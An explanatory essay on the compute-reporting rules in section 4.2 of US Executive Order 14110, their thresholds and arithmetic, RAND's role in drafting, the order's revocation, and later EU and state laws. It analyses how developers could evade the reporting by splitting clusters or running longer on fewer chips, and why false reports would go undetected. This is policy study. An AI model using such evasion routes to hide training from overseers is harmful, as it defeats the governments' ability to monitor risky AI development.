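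The Chip Security Act deals only with the location of exported chips, so a chip in an approved data centre would pass every check even if its owner rented it to a Chinese company. The quoted wording covers chips that were "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" to a foreign country, so it doesn't appear to apply to a chip that was already abroad and stays with the same owner.

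## The October 2023 US executive order and its reporting thresholds

On 30 October 2023, six days after CNAS published its plan for a chip registry, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can place duties on companies only where Congress has given the president that power, and any later president can cancel it.

The official version of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects as different as hiring discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated pictures. The rules on monitoring AI training are in section 4.2, which takes up less than three pages.

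### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown they intended to. The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights, that are useful in many settings and are good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

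These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of "red team" tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

The government's standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few listed dangers, such as biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The section didn't require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

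The second group was anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster, including individuals. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, but not who used it or what for.

Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The act also lets the government collect information from companies, and section 4.2 of the order used only that power. A developer could train a model of any size as long as it filed its reports.

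### The thresholds in chips and days

Because the definition depends on what a finished model can do, the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and supplied interim ones for the meantime:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations of training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations of training |
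| A computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second |

CIO Dive mistakenly gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would take a million clusters of the reportable size. In fact, one such cluster running at full speed would reach the model threshold in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

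or just under 12 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would need

10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 H100s.

The order doesn't specify a number format for measuring computing capacity. An owner who used NVIDIA's rating for 8-bit numbers, which is twice its rating for 16-bit numbers, would reach the threshold with 50,000 chips, so two owners of identical clusters could disagree about whether they had to report.

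Either figure was very large for 2023. Amazon's cluster had 20,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s across all its sites at the end of that year. Probably nobody had a cluster large enough to report when Biden signed the order.

The two main thresholds also fit each other badly. Large training runs usually last for months, not 12 days. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer needs

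10^26 / (90 × 8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 12,900 H100s

at full speed, or about 32,000 if the chips average 40% of it. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster a third of the reportable size, and the government would have only the developer's own report to go on. Splitting the chips between two sites would have a similar effect, because the cluster threshold counts only machines in a single data centre.

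The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one and less than a third of the compute that trained GPT-3. A hundred H100s could reach it in 12 days, so a well-funded university laboratory could do so. The order doesn't explain the number, but presumably the drafters worried that a small specialised model could help somebody design a pathogen. The order also doesn't define training "primarily" on biological data, so a developer who mixed protein sequences with ordinary text might have been able to choose which threshold applied.

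According to CIO Dive, a senior administration official said that the general threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation of models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises the American threshold as arbitrary, noting that some of the largest existing models were already capable enough for harmful uses, yet all fell below it. The same models came under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

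In practice, the two thresholds differ in who can afford to cross them. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates that the compute for 10^26 operations costs about $104 million and the compute for 10^25 about $10.4 million. At 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 27.8 million H100-hours, which cost $69.4 million at $2.50 an hour. Clark adds 50% to reach the larger figure. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run by March 2024. Many companies had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral was among them.

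The high threshold exempted nearly every company from reporting, and a company that could spend $100 million on chips could afford the cost of reporting. But it also meant that officials would learn nothing through section 4.2 about models like GPT-4, which had prompted the order.

### Cloud companies with foreign customers

A second set of duties concerned American companies that rent out computing power. It rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The order relied on the emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign hacking in 2015. Biden's message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, describes the hacking as a continuing threat and presents the new duties as a response to it.

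Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to identify that customer. Foreign resellers of American computing power would have to pass on the same information. A further proposal, due within 180 days, would require the resellers to check each foreign customer's name and address and keep records of how the customer paid and which internet addresses it logged in from.

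Until the Commerce Department chose its own test, a cloud customer's training run had to be reported only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign company that rented 32,000 H100s for three months could have trained a model above the first threshold without triggering a report. The requirement didn't cover American customers, though Egan and Heim's scheme would have included them.

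### Where the ideas came from

The cloud provisions extend the order on cloud customers that President Trump signed in January 2021, which the 2023 order refers to. The origins of the reporting duties are harder to trace, since the 2023 order cites no research.

The order's general aim had been proposed before. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI and should build their own capacity to measure it. They warned that companies would otherwise exploit the gap by deploying technology that harms others. But they wanted governments to do the measuring themselves or pay research institutions to do it, for example by counting scientific papers by country to see how competitive each country is. Section 4.2 of the order instead required companies to report the information. The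 paper and the order share little beyond their goal, so there is no reason to treat the paper as a source for the order.

Two officials of the research institute RAND made proposals much closer to the final text. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had earlier worked at the White House on technology policy. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. His colleague Alstott (2023) testified to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott recommended that owners report any cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and he suggested requiring developers to protect their models from theft above a threshold of 10^26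 operations.

| Proposal | Training run | Cluster | What would be required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | More than 10^27 "bit operations" | More than 1,000 AI chips | Reports under the Defense Production Act |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 10^26 operations, as an example | None | Safety standards, perhaps licences |
| Alstott, September 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10,000 advanced chips | Cluster reports, security measures, independent assessment |
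| Executive order, October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s | Reports under the Defense Production Act |

Matheny doesn't define his unit. If each calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, as is common, his limit is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, which is below the order's threshold but above GPT-4's training compute.

The shared figure of 10^26 is weak evidence of influence. Anyone who wanted a round number above the training compute of every existing model would have arrived at it, and Alstott describes it as several times more than any earlier system had used. Matheny's testimony is stronger evidence, because he had named the law that Biden later used and the same three objects as the order: clusters, training runs and finished models. Still, Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked in the White House and might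 have proposed what their former colleagues were already considering.

Better evidence of influence comes from people who described the drafting. Much of it is collected in a hostile letter that Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to Matheny in September 2024. Cruz cites a December 2023 Politico article, which reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that, a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

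Both sides agree that RAND contributed, but they dispute how much. The letter doesn't identify any sentence or number that came from RAND. Cruz was also making a political case, and accused RAND of helping the government to censor Americans. He claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but section 4.2 doesn't support this. The order makes developers describe their security, but doesn't require them to meet security standards as Alstott wanted. It accepts companies' own test results, whereas he wanted independent assessors to review models before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones. Its customer checks cover only foreigners, while his would have covered anyone running a very large computation.

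Cruz also suggested that RAND's ties to the industry had shaped the order. Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023. The largest gift, $10.5 million, came in October, the month of the order. Matheny could spend it as he chose, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. He allocated it to policy training, RAND's graduate school, research on China and a fund to inform policymakers about technology and security.

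These ties are a fair reason to ask who benefited. But Cruz is wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of the AI companies, since most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The order's thresholds also affected companies like Anthropic first.

The only evidence that the other researchers of 2023 influenced the order is that their proposals resemble it. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed compulsory reports, and their paper had authors from the largest AI companies, so the drafters may well have read it. Shavit's and Baker's schemes had almost no influence on section 4.2.

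### What the order left out

Less than four months after the order, Sastry and colleagues described four ways governments could use compute to see what developers are doing and four ways to enforce limits. The eight include a worldwide chip registry, workload monitoring that preserves the owner's privacy, physical limits on the links between chips, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run can start. Section 4.2 of the order contains one of the eight, compulsory reports of training compute.

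The order did not require chips to log anything or use attestation to prove which firmware they were running. The government would learn the location of large clusters but not the identification numbers of their chips, and section 4.2 did not provide for inspectors. The Commerce Department could ask developers for "information, reports, or records", which was broad enough to include a training transcript, but nobody yet had a proven method for detecting a false transcript.

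This is probably because hardware controls were not ready. The department had 90 days to act, and CNAS later estimated that leading firms would need at least 18 months to develop secure on-chip mechanisms. Matheny had asked for controls built into AI chips in the same testimony, but he listed them among the "moon shots" that the government should invest in. He also suggested allowing exports of chips for harmless uses if somebody could slow them down remotely, but Biden's order included neither idea.

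The reports therefore depended on the companies' honesty. The Defense Production Act punishes wilful refusal to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a $100 million training run, though the threat of prison may have worried executives more.

Officials could have compared the reports with one another, as the 2020 report on verifiable claims had suggested for auditors, but this would have caught only crude lies. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at half its theoretical speed, performs 10^26 operations every 23 days, which is enough for nearly 16 reportable models a year. If a company owned one and reported two models, officials could not have told from the reports whether it had hidden a third.

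Checking for hidden clusters would have been easier and would not have needed special chips. Based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate for Amazon's cluster, 100,000 H100s would draw more than 125 megawatts even without cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023, so officials could have checked electricity records and asked each American owner what was inside.

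Cloud companies also hold records that would help to check what a developer reports. Ansari cites research in which software used signals such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. He notes that nobody has systematically tested this against customers who disguise their work. The method would still have given officials a second source of information on honest and careless companies, but section 4.2 didn't require it.

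### From the first reports to revocation

In late January 2024, as the order's 90-day deadline arrived, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report confidentially to the Commerce Department. At about the same time, the department proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on models and clusters above the thresholds, including activities planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. The bureau had tested a survey of companies earlier that year. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed threshold for clusters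 from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The department had finished neither rule when Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, his first day back as president, Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order was issued on 23 January and directed agencies to review their actions under the already rescinded order.

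Section 4.2 lasted less than 15 months. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) found no known model above 10^26 operations, so the general threshold may never have applied to a finished model. It also covered planned and ongoing training, so the Commerce Department may have received reports on models that became public later. Developers seldom publish their compute, so outsiders could also have missed a model above the threshold.

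Ansari gives the order more credit. He thinks it showed that compute-based reporting was administratively possible and that reporting by cloud providers was feasible, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to deceive. The first claim is reasonable, since developers did file reports. But the order didn't show that cloud reporting was feasible, because it only told the Commerce Department to propose rules for providers, and those rules never took effect.

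Trump returned to the subject in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model revealed serious weaknesses in computer security. His Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump signed this narrowed version more than a week after calling off the release of another, and that it doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models.

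The 2026 order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because officials learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's test results. But developers can decline to take part, and officials get access shortly before release, after training is over.

### Compute thresholds in later laws

By the time Trump revoked the order, others had begun to adopt its main reporting threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that scholars, AI companies and governments around the world had come to support compute thresholds.

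The EU's AI Act set its threshold at a tenth of the executive order's. Developers whose models exceed it must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold, so it stays the same until the European Commission changes it.

California also came close to copying the order's cluster threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train. It defined a computing cluster by the order's figures of 10^20 operations per second and links of over 100 gigabits per second. Operators would have had to identify any customer, foreign or American, who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's machines.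 These requirements would have gone further than section 4.2, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In September 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the earlier bill's cluster threshold and customer checks. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. All developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

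New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 operations, and Illinois's SB 315 relies on a compute threshold too. Also in December 2025, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the state thresholds stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

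No model on the market in 2023 met the threshold, but the newest models now exceed it. Training Grok 4 took about five times the threshold amount of compute. This supports the official's description of the threshold as forward-looking, although the federal rule that contained it was no longer in place by then.

The European, Californian and New York laws let developers count their own compute, and none requires evidence from the chips. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain, which relies on voluntary testing, had no independent technical way to check reported compute. They also could not confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run, or detect a developer that had split its training among several companies to stay below a threshold. But the EU can demand information and impose fines, so a developer that lies there takes a larger risk than one that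 lied under Biden's order.

Regulators could compare hardware reports with the developers' figures. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls for compulsory reports of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. It warns that otherwise somebody could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. The United States had required such hardware reports for about a year, but only for the very largest clusters.
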